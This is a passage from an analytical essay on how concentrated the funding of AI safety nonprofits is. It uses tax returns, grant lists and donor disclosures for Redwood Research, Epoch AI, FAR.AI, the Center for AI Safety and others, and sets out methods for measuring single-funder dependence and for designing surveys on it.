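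### Redwood's returns for 2021 to 2024

Redwood has four years of tax returns. The contributions, spending and net assets below come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, and the middle column shows how much of the money can be traced to Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

| Year | Contributions | From Open Philanthropy | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
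| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $9,420,000 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $10,700,000 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $8,300,000 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $0 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |
| Total | $35,281,659 | $28,420,000 | $30,614,092 | |

Over the four years, Redwood received $4.7 million more in contributions than it spent. It built a large reserve in 2021, its first year, and drew on it in each of the next three.

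The spending column overstates what Redwood's own work cost in 2023. According to data from the 2024 return, compiled by the website Siviq, $5,097,655 of the 2023 total, or 40%, was grants to other organizations. Nearly all of that went to Constellation, a shared office for AI safety groups that Redwood had run as a program and turned into a separate charity in 2023. Cause IQ's *Redwood Research Group*, an entry in a database of nonprofits, lists the transfer of a $4,341,360 grant that Redwood had received for Constellation, along with other assets. The only other recipient it lists is Fidelity's donor-advised fund charity, which received $200,000. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* puts the new charity's 2023 contributions at $4,895,655, which is $2,000 less than Redwood's grants excluding the $200,000. Adding the two organizations' incomes together would count this money twice.

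Excluding its grants to other organizations, Redwood spent $7.5 million in 2023 and $2.2 million in 2024. The number of employees on its tax returns fell from 34 to 6. Its work continued in 2024 but on a much smaller scale, partly because it spun off Constellation.

Six gifts probably made up all $21.4 million of the contributions in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million over 18 months, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) listed $1,274,000 from Jaan Tallinn. These add up to $11,974,000, exactly the contributions on that year's return. For 2023, Open Philanthropy's grant list has $5.3 million for Redwood and $3 million for Constellation's office. Cause IQ found another $598,000 from Founders Pledge, and the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 (*Redwood Research Group, Inc*, 2023). These four gifts add up to $9,398,000, which also matches that year's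 return exactly. Both sums are very unlikely to match by chance.

The record for 2021 is less complete. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants worth $9.42 million, which leaves $4.48 million from unidentified donors. The table also assumes that Redwood recorded all four grants in 2021, and it counts grants that reached Redwood through other charities as Open Philanthropy's.

The 18-month grant dates from August 2022, so it was meant to last until about the beginning of 2024, but Redwood recorded all of it in 2022. According to Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, Redwood ended that year with $10 million in cash and only $15,801 in grants still to come, so the funder had apparently paid the full amount in advance. Accrual accounting therefore doesn't seem to explain the later collapse in revenue, which would have risen and fallen in much the same way if Redwood had counted only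 cash received.

### Was the 2024 figure a warning?

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, opens with the example of Redwood, whose total revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The essay refers to "the donors who stopped giving" and treats the drop as a sign of how fragile independent AI safety work is. It leaves open whether a funder had decided to stop, a grant cycle had ended or priorities had changed.

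The grant dates favor the second explanation. Redwood received $10.7 million in August 2022 and another $5.3 million for general support in 2023. It began 2024 with net assets of $8.3 million, more than three times what it spent on its own work that year, so it could go a year without a new grant.

The essay also describes Redwood as burning through its assets, which fell from $12 million to $6.5 million during 2024. According to Siviq's data, most of that drop was not money spent on operations. Liabilities fell by $3.6 million in the same year, offsetting two thirds of the drop, and cash and savings rose from $5.6 million to $6.1 million. The assets that shrank were mainly classed as "other assets", and by the end of 2024 all that remained in that category was a balance with Constellation. Much of the change therefore probably came from separating the two organizations' finances.

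Redwood spent $2.9 million more than it received in 2024, but its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. The difference comes from an adjustment of $1,099,065, which the return labels "book/tax GAAP adjustment" without further explanation. If the adjustment was income, Redwood's 2024 revenue was about $1.1 million rather than $22,060, which would still be a steep fall. According to the return, no independent accountant had audited the accounts.

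The later funding is the strongest evidence that donors hadn't abandoned Redwood. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, published in September 2026, reports that Coefficient awarded Redwood $36,566,000 in November 2025, more than all the contributions Redwood received from 2021 to 2024. Redwood wasn't close to running out of money at the time, since its cash at the end of 2024 would have lasted until early 2027 at that year's rate of spending.

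If the new grant is unconditional and Redwood recorded it in full, revenue for 2025 will be more than 1,600 times the 2024 figure. Neither this rise nor the fall in 2024 is a good measure of how much work Redwood did in those years.

Still, the essay is right that Redwood depended on a few large grants, and the later funding supports this point because it came from the same funder as before. In the years when Redwood did raise money, most of it came from Open Philanthropy, which supplied 68% of revenue in 2021, 89% in 2022 and 83% in 2023. In 2024, the largest donor can't have given more than $9,659, or 44% of revenue. By the usual threshold of one half, that year alone would suggest that Redwood did not depend on any single funder.

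### Three ways to smooth the figures

An analyst can deal with uneven income by adding up several years, by using spending as the denominator, or by spreading each grant over the period it was meant to cover. These methods give the following results for Open Philanthropy's share of Redwood's funding.

| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded income | 68% | 89% | 83% | 0% | 79% |
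| Grants recorded in the year, divided by spending | 402% | 84% | 66% | 0% | 93% |
| Share of spending, if all money in hand is mixed | 68% | 78% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Share of income, with every gift spread over 18 months | 68% | 73% | 83% | 83% | 77% |

The easiest method is to add up the four years. Dividing Open Philanthropy's $28.4 million in grants by Redwood's total revenue of $36.0 million gives a share of 79%, without guessing when Redwood spent the money. The 2021 grants are the least certain part of this figure because they can't be matched to the return as exactly as the later ones. Even if none of them had passed through Redwood's accounts, Open Philanthropy's share would still be 53%.

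The share depends on where the period ends. If Redwood recorded the whole new grant in 2025 and had no other income that year, adding 2025 would raise the share from 79% to 90%, even though Redwood had at most two months of that year to spend the grant.

Spending is steadier than income, but dividing by it isn't enough to solve the problem, because the grants in the numerator still arrive in large, irregular amounts. This is why the second row ranges from 402% to zero. The 2023 figure is also flawed because the spending includes the money that Redwood passed to Constellation.

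A better version of the measure attributes each year's spending to the funders whose money paid for it. Bank balances don't show which donor's money was spent, so the third row assumes that Redwood pooled all its money and that each year's spending drew on every source in proportion to its share of the pool. Under that assumption, about 81% of Redwood's reserves at the start of 2024 came from Open Philanthropy. Almost no new money arrived that year to dilute that share, so Open Philanthropy paid for about 80% of the year's spending. If the unexplained $1.1 million was new money from someone else, the figure is 71%.

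Spreading grants over their terms comes closest to how funders and grantees plan, but funders don't always publish the terms. Open Philanthropy's description of the 2023 grant, for example, doesn't include one. The fourth row spreads the gifts of 2021, 2022 and 2023 over an assumed 18 months, the term of the 2022 grant, with assumed starts in July 2021, August 2022 and July 2023. It leaves out the $3 million for Constellation's office, which Redwood passed along, and counts the tiny gifts of 2024 entirely in that year.

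The analyst has to spread every donor's gifts across years in the same way. Big grants are easier to spread because they have announcements and sometimes published terms. But if the analyst spread only those and left smaller gifts in the year they arrived, Open Philanthropy's share for Redwood in 2024 would be 99% instead of 83%, because the calculation would include its money from 2023 but omit the smaller donors' money from that year.

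A grant like Resolution's can also be spread over the years it covers, with the conditional part added only once Resolution earns it. Suppose the $108 million base covered 2026 to 2028 in equal parts, and other donors gave nothing in 2026 and $20 million in each of the next two years. Coefficient's share would be 100% in 2026 and 64% in 2027 and 2028, before counting any of the conditional $52 million.

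For Redwood, the choice among the workable methods hardly matters, because the same funder was dominant in every year with substantial income. It matters more for an organization that changes funders. Suppose a group gets all its money from one foundation for two years, then the same amount from another for the next two. Over four years, each foundation's share is 50%, so the group falls just short of the threshold for single-funder dependence, even though it depended completely on one funder at a time. A shorter period reduces this problem, but it has to be long enough to cover a typical grant. Two or three years is a reasonable compromise when most grants last that long. Over the three years to the end of 2024, the share of Redwood's main funder was 86%.

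## What do organizations say about their own funding in reports and surveys?

Working out how much of Redwood's money came from one funder took four years of tax returns and several donors' grant lists. An organization can spare outsiders that work by publishing what each funder gave. Neither the US nor the UK generally requires charities to name their donors publicly, so this disclosure is mostly voluntary, and some organizations name no donors. Among those that do, the most useful lists give the amount and date of every large gift. Lists that group donors into bands, such as "$100,000 to $500,000", are less useful, and lists of names without amounts are less useful still.

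### Amounts by funder: Epoch AI

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, often with its purpose, going back to June 2022. Adding up the entries by year gives these figures:

| Year | Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Coefficient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,960,000 | $0 | 100% |
| 2023 | $7,111,123 | $100,000 | 99% |
| 2024 | $4,132,488 | $80,000 | 98% |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86% |
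| 2026, to October | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 98% |
| Total | $47,845,707 | $2,211,000 | 96% |

Epoch's page lists the people behind several gifts made through donor-advised funds, including Jaan Tallinn and the researcher Carl Shulman. Tax filings would normally show only the charities that sent the money.

Coefficient has described its latest renewal for Epoch as $68 million over three years, but the largest entry on Epoch's page is $22.7 million in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that. Epoch is probably listing one year's money at a time. Listing the whole $68 million would raise Coefficient's share of the total from 96% to 98%. The difference is small because Epoch's other donors give so little. For an organization with two large funders, listing one grant by installment and the other in full could change which funder appeared larger.

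The list also covers only part of Epoch's income. It leaves out gifts below $70,000, gives no amount for Schmidt Sciences' support of a pilot project, and names clients such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the fees they paid. Epoch also invests some of its funds, partly in semiconductor and AI stocks. Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income since 2022 would fall to half only if the missing items added up to $45.6 million. That is very unlikely, because it would mean an average of $3.5 million for each of the 13 clients and partners on the page, which can list engagements worth as little as $30,000. For 2025 alone, $7.2 million would be enough. Epoch writes that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so this is also doubtful, but possible.

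### Bands

Any donor missing from Epoch's list gave less than $70,000, so the cutoff works like a single band. A fully banded list gives a range for every donor, and how much readers can learn from it depends on the whole list.

Suppose a group with $4 million in income, all of it from donors, lists one donor at "$1 million or more". That entry alone puts the donor's share anywhere from 25% to 100%. If the list shows only six other donors, each in the $100,000 to $250,000 band, those six gave between $0.6 million and $1.5 million in total. The large donor must have given the remaining $2.5 million to $3.4 million, or 63% to 85% of the group's income. Readers can therefore use the lower bands to work out whether the group depends on one funder, even when the top band has no upper limit. They can't do this if the list is incomplete or the group doesn't publish its total income.

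### Names without amounts: GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London-based research and training organization, spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many donors on two giving platforms. The report doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell from it what share of GovAI's work Coefficient paid for.

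Funders' records supply some of the missing figures. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, a list of that funder's grants, includes two from February 2025 totaling $3.44 million. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, an entry on a website that compiles grant records, lists SFF's 2025 grant as $756,000, including a $696,000 matching pledge that was probably conditional.

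Coefficient's two grants make up 82% of these identified gifts but equal 29% of GovAI's spending for the year. Neither figure is a top-funder share, because about $7.7 million of the spending has no identified source. That money could have come from Longview, smaller donors, a later Coefficient grant, or funds GovAI already had, including $1 million that Open Philanthropy granted in November 2024.

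A name on a funding page doesn't always mean that the funder gave money. Under the heading "Other funders", Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that Longview and Coefficient have evaluated and endorsed this research group and are recommending it to donors in their networks. An analyst who only counted names would mistake these recommendations for grants. The same page includes figures that annual reports often lack. Forethought asked for $2.4 million to cover its baseline budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand.

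### No names: LawAI

The Institute for Law & AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that staff costs made up about 71% of the institute's $5.1 million in expenses in 2025, but it gives no comparable breakdown of income. The institute thanks "a diverse group of organizations and individuals" without naming any of them.

An analyst can still compare the expense figure with funders' own records. If a funder's records showed $2.6 million for LawAI's work in 2025, that funder would have covered about half of the year's costs. But the analyst has to guess which funders to check, and would miss individual donors.

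### What UK accounts must disclose

UK charities prepare their accounts under the Charities SORP (Statement of Recommended Practice), which sets the sector's accounting rules. The SORP committee considered making charities identify all material donations and contracts by name and amount, which would have produced lists much like Epoch's. The Charity Finance Group, which represents people who manage charities' money, warned that disclosure could breach donors' privacy and discourage them from giving (Civil Society News, *Charity Finance Group 'concerned' about plan to require charities to name donors*). The committee dropped the idea in 2017 (Civil Society News, *Charities will not have to name donors, says SORP Committee*, 2017).

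The trustees' report that accompanies a charity's accounts is less specific. Liberty Accounts' *Trustees' annual report*, a help page from an accounting software company, lists a description of the "principal funding sources" among the report's contents. A sentence about "grants from foundations" would seem to be enough. The Charities SORP presents its extra disclosures as a way to be transparent to donors and other stakeholders, and a charity can do that without naming its donors.

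A new version of the SORP applies to financial years that start on or after January 1, 2026, so most accounts under it will appear in 2027 or later. ICAEW's *Trustees' report disclosures*, a guide from a professional body for accountants, explains that the new rules sort charities by income into three tiers, with boundaries at £500,000 and £15 million. A UK charity with GovAI's budget would fall in the middle tier.

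UK charities must disclose more about the grants they make than about the gifts they receive. A charity may withhold grantees' names if publishing them could cause serious harm. Even then, it must publish the number, total value and general purpose of those grants and state that it has used the exemption, according to the law firm Wedlake Bell's newsletter, *Charity & Philanthropy Focus*. As in the US, an analyst may therefore learn more from a foundation's accounts than from its grantees'.

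UK accounts might not cover all of GovAI. Its annual report mentions a "UK subsidiary", and the SFF grant went to "Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc.", so the parent organization appears to be a US corporation. Separate accounts for the subsidiary might show the parent as its main funder.

### FAR.AI's $30 million

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety and runs events for the field, also describes its funders as diverse. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its January 14 announcement, reports more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 from "a diverse group of leading organizations". It names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. It does not give an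 amount for any of them.

One amount is available in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which reproduces the grantmaker's description and records a grant of $28,675,000 over three years from September 2025. The money was for a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship program, and a governance team. These plans are much the same as those in the announcement.

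FAR.AI raised "over" $30 million in commitments, so this one grant of $28.675 million made up at most 95.6% of the total. At that maximum, all the other funders together promised about $1.3 million. Even if the other four principal supporters had shared that sum equally, the Hirschman–Herfindahl index would be 0.91. Economists read the inverse of the index as the number of equal-sized sources that would be equally concentrated, which here is 1.1, although there were five principal supporters.

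However, 96% is the September grant's maximum share, and Coefficient had already made FAR.AI another grant. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* lists $6,650,000 over two years, awarded in April 2025 for events and other field-building work. The two grants add up to $35.3 million, more than the headline's $30 million. Either FAR.AI raised well over $30 million, or its total left out some or all of the April grant. If the total included both grants in full, the September grant made up at most 81% of it, but Coefficient's combined share could be close to 100%.

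The September grant of $28.675 million over three years averages about $9.6 million a year. The April grant adds $3.3 million a year while both are running. Calculating the top funder's share of FAR.AI's income also requires knowing how much FAR.AI received from everyone else over the same period.

The September grant's share of each year's new money depends on how the other grants are spread over time. Suppose commitments were exactly $30 million and didn't include the April grant. If the remaining $1.3 million was also spread evenly over three years, the September grant would supply 96% of the new money each year. If the $1.3 million was all for the first year, the September grant would supply 88% of that year's new money and 100% in the next two.

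FAR.AI may also have income that the announcement doesn't cover, such as earlier grants, fees or returns on savings. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy pays for FAR.AI's grants to academics and independent researchers. Including that money would increase Coefficient's share of FAR.AI's income, but it wouldn't mean that Coefficient paid for more of FAR.AI's own research.

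Still, the announcement and the grant records show that FAR.AI probably depends on Coefficient. Coefficient's September grant would be half or less of the 2025 commitments only if they totaled at least $57.4 million, or $70.7 million if both Coefficient grants are counted. An organization that had raised that much would be very unlikely to announce "over $30 million". Coefficient therefore very probably supplied most of the money promised to FAR.AI in 2025, although its exact share of FAR.AI's income is not yet known.

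### The nearest surveys

A survey could collect the missing amounts from many organizations at once, but no published survey appears to have asked AI safety organizations across the field about their largest funder, its share of their income, or their runway (how long their current money would last). The closest surveys cover effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and counts AI safety among its main causes.

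The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) ran one of these surveys for Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors. It covered "meta" work, meaning projects that help other people do good, such as charity research, career advice and community building. CEARCH's *EA Meta Funding Survey* invited any organization or individual that had tried to raise money for such work to describe its experience of the funding landscape, and promised anonymity. The last reminder, *Final Call EA Meta Funding Survey*, estimated that the survey would take one to three minutes, which is too short a time to look up three years of accounts.

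In its summary of the results, CEARCH calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The main survey result in the summary is that there was no strong evidence that projects in the US and UK found it easier to get money than projects elsewhere. CEARCH had so many doubts about the sample that it largely kept its prior view that US and UK projects do find it easier.

The same summary reports that three core funders (Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and SFF) supplied 82% of EA meta funding. This figure comes from CEARCH's analysis of total giving, not from a survey, so it is a donor-side share. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of the roughly $419 million that CEARCH counted for 2021 to 2023, or 71%. Nearly two thirds of the $419 million went to a category that includes AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, so EA meta funding overlaps with AI safety funding.

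A more recent survey covered effective-giving groups, which evaluate charities, raise money for them, or both. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo for the charity Giving What We Can, draws largely on this survey and on an unpublished spreadsheet of the money these groups direct. The memo counts more than 70 organizations but doesn't include the survey questions or the number of groups that replied.

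Moore identifies Coefficient as the largest single funder of meta charities and estimates its budget for effective-giving groups at about $7 million a year. Divided equally among 70 groups, that would be $100,000 each, which might be most of a tiny group's income but a negligible share of a large one's.

### What silence does to a survey

Even when a survey's questions are good, some organizations won't answer. Suppose a researcher sends a survey to 100 organizations, 40 reply, and 24 of those get more than half of their income from one funder. The finding that 60% depend on a single funder then applies only to the 40 that replied.

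If none of the 60 silent organizations is dependent, the true number is 24 out of 100. If all of them are, it is 84. In general, when r of N organizations reply and d of those are dependent, the true proportion lies between

d / N and (d + N − r) / N

The gap between the two limits is (N − r) / N, the proportion of organizations that didn't reply. Here the gap is 60 percentage points, so the survey can't show whether most organizations are dependent.

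A conventional margin of error would make the result look much more precise. For 40 replies out of 100, the usual 95% formula gives a range of roughly 48% to 72%, but it assumes the 40 are a random sample of the 100. The true figure lies within that range only if between 40% and 80% of the organizations that didn't reply are dependent, and the survey provides no evidence of that.

More replies narrow the possible range for the true share. If 90 of 100 organizations answered and 54 of them were dependent, the true share would be between 54% and 64%, so most of the field would certainly be dependent. If 60% of respondents are dependent, the replies alone prove a majority only when the response rate is above 83%.

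The researcher can also use public records to look up the organizations that didn't reply. Suppose grant lists and accounts show that 27 of the 60 are dependent and 18 are not, leaving 15 unknown. The limits then narrow from 24% and 84% to 51% and 66%, without any extra replies. This only works if the researcher knows who replied, so the survey can't be fully anonymous. It can still be confidential, with the researcher knowing the names but publishing only totals.

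An open invitation like CEARCH's has no fixed list of organizations, so N is unknown and nobody can calculate a response rate or the limits above. A survey of AI safety organizations would need to start with a published list and a rule for which organizations belong on it.

### Who is likely not to answer

CEARCH expected funded people and organizations to be less likely to take its survey because they would be busy with their projects, while those who had missed out on funding might welcome a chance to complain. The same bias in a survey about dependence could leave out organizations that rely on one large, secure grant, and so underestimate dependence.

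Other kinds of nonresponse would also make funding look less concentrated than it is. An organization whose main donor wants to stay anonymous may skip the question, as may a policy group that presents itself as independent. Organizations that closed after losing their only large funder can't reply, although they are the clearest cases of dependence. Groups with many donors have more reason to answer, because the answer reflects well on them.

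But some nonresponse would make the figure too high. A large think tank with dozens of funders and a small AI program might ignore a survey from a field it doesn't consider its own. A university group may be unable to answer because the university keeps its accounts. The overall error could therefore go in either direction, though the reasons to expect too low a figure seem stronger for independent nonprofits.

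Who runs the survey also matters. A grantee may hesitate to tell one funder how much it relies on another, or suspect that its answer will affect its next grant. An independent surveyor would reduce these concerns, especially if it promised not to show individual replies to funders.

### Questions that would produce comparable answers

"Who is your largest funder?" is too vague, because one organization may answer for the current year and another for its whole history. These questions would produce more comparable data:

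1. In each of your last three completed financial years, what were your total income, your income from gifts and grants, and your spending?
2. Over the same three years together, how much of your income came from your largest funder? Which body sent the money, and which body chose the grant?
3. For every grant longer than a year, what were the total amount, the start and end dates, and any conditions you still have to meet?
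4. How much of the money did you receive in order to pass it on to others?
5. How many months could you continue at your current level of spending with no further payments from anyone? How many if every promised payment arrived except those from your largest funder?

The first two give the numerator and denominator of the top-funder share. The third lets the researcher spread multi-year grants over the years they cover. The fourth separates an organization's own work from its regranting, which is necessary for FAR.AI.

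The fifth question has two parts because "runway" can mean different things. A group with $3 million in cash that spends $250,000 a month can last 12 months if no more money comes in. If it is due to receive $150,000 a month under existing grants, it can last 30 months. But if all of those payments come from its largest funder, it can last only 12 months without that funder. A survey that asked only for "runway" would get a mix of the two figures.

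Some organizations will refuse to give dollar amounts. They could instead choose a band for their largest funder's share of income: up to 25%, over 25% to 50%, over 50% to 75%, or over 75%. These bands keep the size of every gift private but still show whether the largest funder provides more than half of an organization's income, which dollar bands often can't do.

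## Who counts as the funder when money passes through others?

A grantee's books record the legal payer, the body that sent the money. People who ask about dependence often care instead about the adviser, the body that chose the grant, or about the source of wealth. The adviser matters if they fear that a grantmaker will lose interest, and the source of wealth matters if they fear that a fortune will shrink or that its owner will turn to other causes. A family foundation that picks its own grants is all three. In AI safety the three often differ, so an organization's top-funder share depends on which one the analyst counts.

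### One organization, several top-funder shares

Suppose an organization has an income of $10 million. A charity that runs donor-advised funds sends $4 million on Coefficient Giving's advice, and Good Ventures sends $2 million directly. Another $2 million comes through SFF, and donors advised by Longview Philanthropy give the last $2 million.

The charity with the donor-advised funds is the largest funder by payer, at 40%, assuming that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) money came from somewhere else. SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and sometimes uses others. If Coefficient's $4 million also came from an account there, the top payer's share would be 60%, even though two separate advisers had chosen the grants.

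If we group the money by adviser, the top share is 60% in either case, because Coefficient chose both the $4 million grant and the $2 million from Good Ventures. The organization depends on a single funder by this count.

If funders are identified by source of wealth, the answer depends on whose money is in each account. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, calls Good Ventures the "main funder" of Coefficient, so Coefficient may have other funders. The table assumes that Longview's donors are unrelated to the other funders and that none of them gave more than $1 million.

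| Who is behind the money | Largest source of wealth |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna for the $4 million, Tallinn for SFF's $2 million | 60% |
| One other Coefficient donor for the $4 million, Tallinn for SFF's $2 million | 40% |
| Four other donors for the $4 million, Tallinn for SFF's $2 million | 20% |
| Moskovitz and Tuna for both | 80% |

The last row resembles a real case, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. The fund named Jaan Tallinn as the round's funder when it invited applications, but the grant list it later published also names Dustin Moskovitz. The list's 2026 entries add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz, $25 million from Tallinn, and another $9 million that Tallinn will pay only if grantees raise money elsewhere. Moskovitz supplied 46% of the total, and 54% of the unconditional part.

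Epoch AI's list of donations shows $646,000 from donors other than Coefficient in 2026. SFF's list shows an award to Epoch of exactly that amount, with $104,000 from Tallinn and $542,000 from Moskovitz, whose fortune is also behind Coefficient. So 84% of the money that seemed to come from elsewhere probably came from the same fortune.

Counting payers can also make funding look more concentrated than it is. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced systems, recommends that most donors give through Every.org, a platform that passes the gifts on in batches, according to METR's *Why donate?* METR's accounts could therefore list many unrelated donors as one payer.

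### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and tries to build up the field, is a good test because two published accounts of its funding seem to conflict. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile from a company that sells data on nonprofits, names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust as major funders in 2024. It finds that no single funder provided half or more of the Center's revenue. Both named funders sponsor donor-advised funds, and the summary, which a language model wrote, gives no amounts for either. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that nearly half of the Center's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient).

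The grant records can be used to check the earlier period. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* lists the first of four grants. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists the second, which paid for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and prizes, and a separate Good Ventures page lists the third. Open Philanthropy called the fourth an "exit grant", meant to provide about a year of operational support.

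| Award date | Amount | Running total | Legal payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | $5,160,000 | Good Ventures |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | $6,593,000 | Possibly Silicon Valley Community Foundation |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | $10,618,729 | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | $12,485,288 | Unknown |

The Center's revenue over the two years was about $22.7 million. The first three grants make up 47% of that, which fits "nearly half". Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* also puts Open Philanthropy's total for the period at about $10.6 million, so the essay's figure probably leaves out the exit grant. Including it raises the share to 55%.

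So the exit grant decides whether the Center counts as dependent on a single funder in those years. If the grant was unconditional, the Center should have recorded it in 2023. But most of it was for work in 2024. If the analyst assigns only a quarter of it to 2023, Open Philanthropy's share is 49%. (A proper calculation would spread all the other gifts over time too.)

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* identifies the payers by compiling grants from their tax returns. It shows two payments from Good Ventures that match the grants of November 2022 and April 2023 to the dollar. Both are labeled 2023 because the foundation's tax year runs from July to June. The February grant isn't among Good Ventures' payments, but the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid the Center $1,455,200 in 2023, which is $22,200 more than that grant. This could be the same money plus a small gift from someone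 else, or it could be a coincidence, since the community foundation holds accounts for many donors, including SFF.

If the match is right, Good Ventures' share as a payer was about 40% and Open Philanthropy's share as an adviser was 47%, excluding the exit grant. Including the grant, and assuming Good Ventures paid it directly, the shares are 49% and 55%. In that case, the Center would have depended on its main adviser but not on its main payer.

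Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* gives 2024 revenue of $10,235,085, so a funder would have needed to give about $5.1 million to provide half. Impala puts the year's largest grant at more than $1.9 million, or about 19% of revenue. The payments that Grantable lists for 2024 total $2.3 million, which leaves $7.9 million without an identified payer, and the list omits National Philanthropic Trust. Impala's finding may well be correct, but these records are too incomplete to confirm it.

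Even if no payer supplied half of the Center's revenue, one person could have done so by giving through several payers. Tallinn is the largest identifiable source of money for 2024. SFF lists three awards of his money to the Center that year, totaling $2,446,000, or 24% of revenue. That is more than twice the largest payment on Grantable's list for the year.

Some of Tallinn's money may have arrived later and been recorded under another funder's name. Kindora, a grants database, shows that the charity Founders Pledge paid the AI Objectives Institute $538,000 in 2025, the same amount SFF had awarded the institute from Tallinn's money in its 2024 round. Impala lists Founders Pledge as one of the Center's funders in 2025. If the Center's $1,146,000 from the same round also came through Founders Pledge in 2025, only $1.3 million of the 2024 awards, or 13% of revenue, counts toward 2024.

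Both descriptions of the Center can therefore be right. Open Philanthropy directed about half of the Center's funding in 2022 and 2023 and then made an exit grant. By 2024, no funder is known to have provided half, although most of the money can't be traced.

The Center's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, files its own return and so needs a separate calculation. Cause IQ lists its 2023 revenue as $718,870. SFF awarded the Action Fund $420,000 of Tallinn's money in the second half of that year. If the Action Fund recorded the award in 2023, Tallinn supplied 58% of its revenue for the year.

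### What a matching pledge is worth

Grantees don't always receive the amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes as awards. In 2025, SFF recommended $548,000 of Tallinn's money for METR. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that METR had already received $120,000 of this as a "speculation grant", which SFF awards before a round is finished. The rest was a pledge by Tallinn to match, dollar for dollar, up to $428,000 that METR raised from others by September 30, 2026.

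If a grantee raises D dollars from eligible donors, the matching rate is r and the limit is M, it receives

the smaller of M and r × D

If METR had raised no outside money, it would have received only the first $120,000 from Tallinn. With $200,000 from others, it would have received $320,000 from him in total, and with $428,000 or more, it would have received the full $548,000.

Applicants choose a matching rate, r, from 0.25 to 4. Until the pledge reaches its limit, it supplies r/(1 + r) of the combined total of gifts and matching money, which is 20% at the lowest rate, 50% at a rate of 1, and 80% at the highest. GovAI chose 0.25 for its pledge of $696,000, so it had to raise $2,784,000 elsewhere to receive the full amount.

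The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) sets out the rules for its matching pledges in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. Grantees claim the money quarterly by documenting the gifts they have received, and they can claim part of a pledge. The pledges are conditional and aren't legally binding, so anyone adding up SFF's awards should keep them separate from ordinary grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records the whole $548,000 as a grant, but notes that it includes matching money.

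METR probably claimed most or all of its matching pledge. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows $13.6 million in contributions for 2024, so raising another $428,000 in the following years shouldn't have been hard. SFF's list doesn't show how much METR claimed, but this hardly affects the estimate of METR's dependence on SFF, since the award equals 0.9% of METR's 2024 revenue without the pledge and 4% with all of it. The same uncertainty can matter a great deal for smaller groups, and matching pledges made up 28% of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

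SFF's list can also understate a grant. It shows $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety in 2025, but the Center had already been awarded a speculation grant of $433,911. Under SFF's rules, the larger amount replaces the smaller one.

One aim of matching pledges is to make grantees less reliant on a few donors. Gifts from the round's own funders don't qualify, even if they come through another organization, so the rule treats the source of the wealth, rather than the payer, as the funder. But gifts from any other foundation do qualify, even if it promised them before the pledge. FAR.AI, for example, had to raise $2,876,000 to claim its full 2025 pledge of $719,000. A third of Coefficient's three-year grant of $28.7 million would have been more than enough, if the money arrived in time and FAR.AI hadn't chosen to exclude Coefficient. FAR.AI could then have claimed the whole pledge without finding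 a new donor. In the 2026 round, Good Ventures' money should no longer qualify, because Moskovitz is now one of the funders.

### Projects inside other charities

A project that is legally part of its fiscal sponsor does not file its own return. In another common arrangement, the project is a separate organization, and the sponsor passes gifts on to it. The project may then file its own return, but the payer in its books is the sponsor.

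Suppose a sponsor hosts 20 projects, each with an income of $500,000 that comes entirely from a different donor. Each project's top-funder share is 100%, but the sponsor's is 5%. An analyst who had only the sponsor's return would rank the sponsor among the least concentrated organizations in the field.

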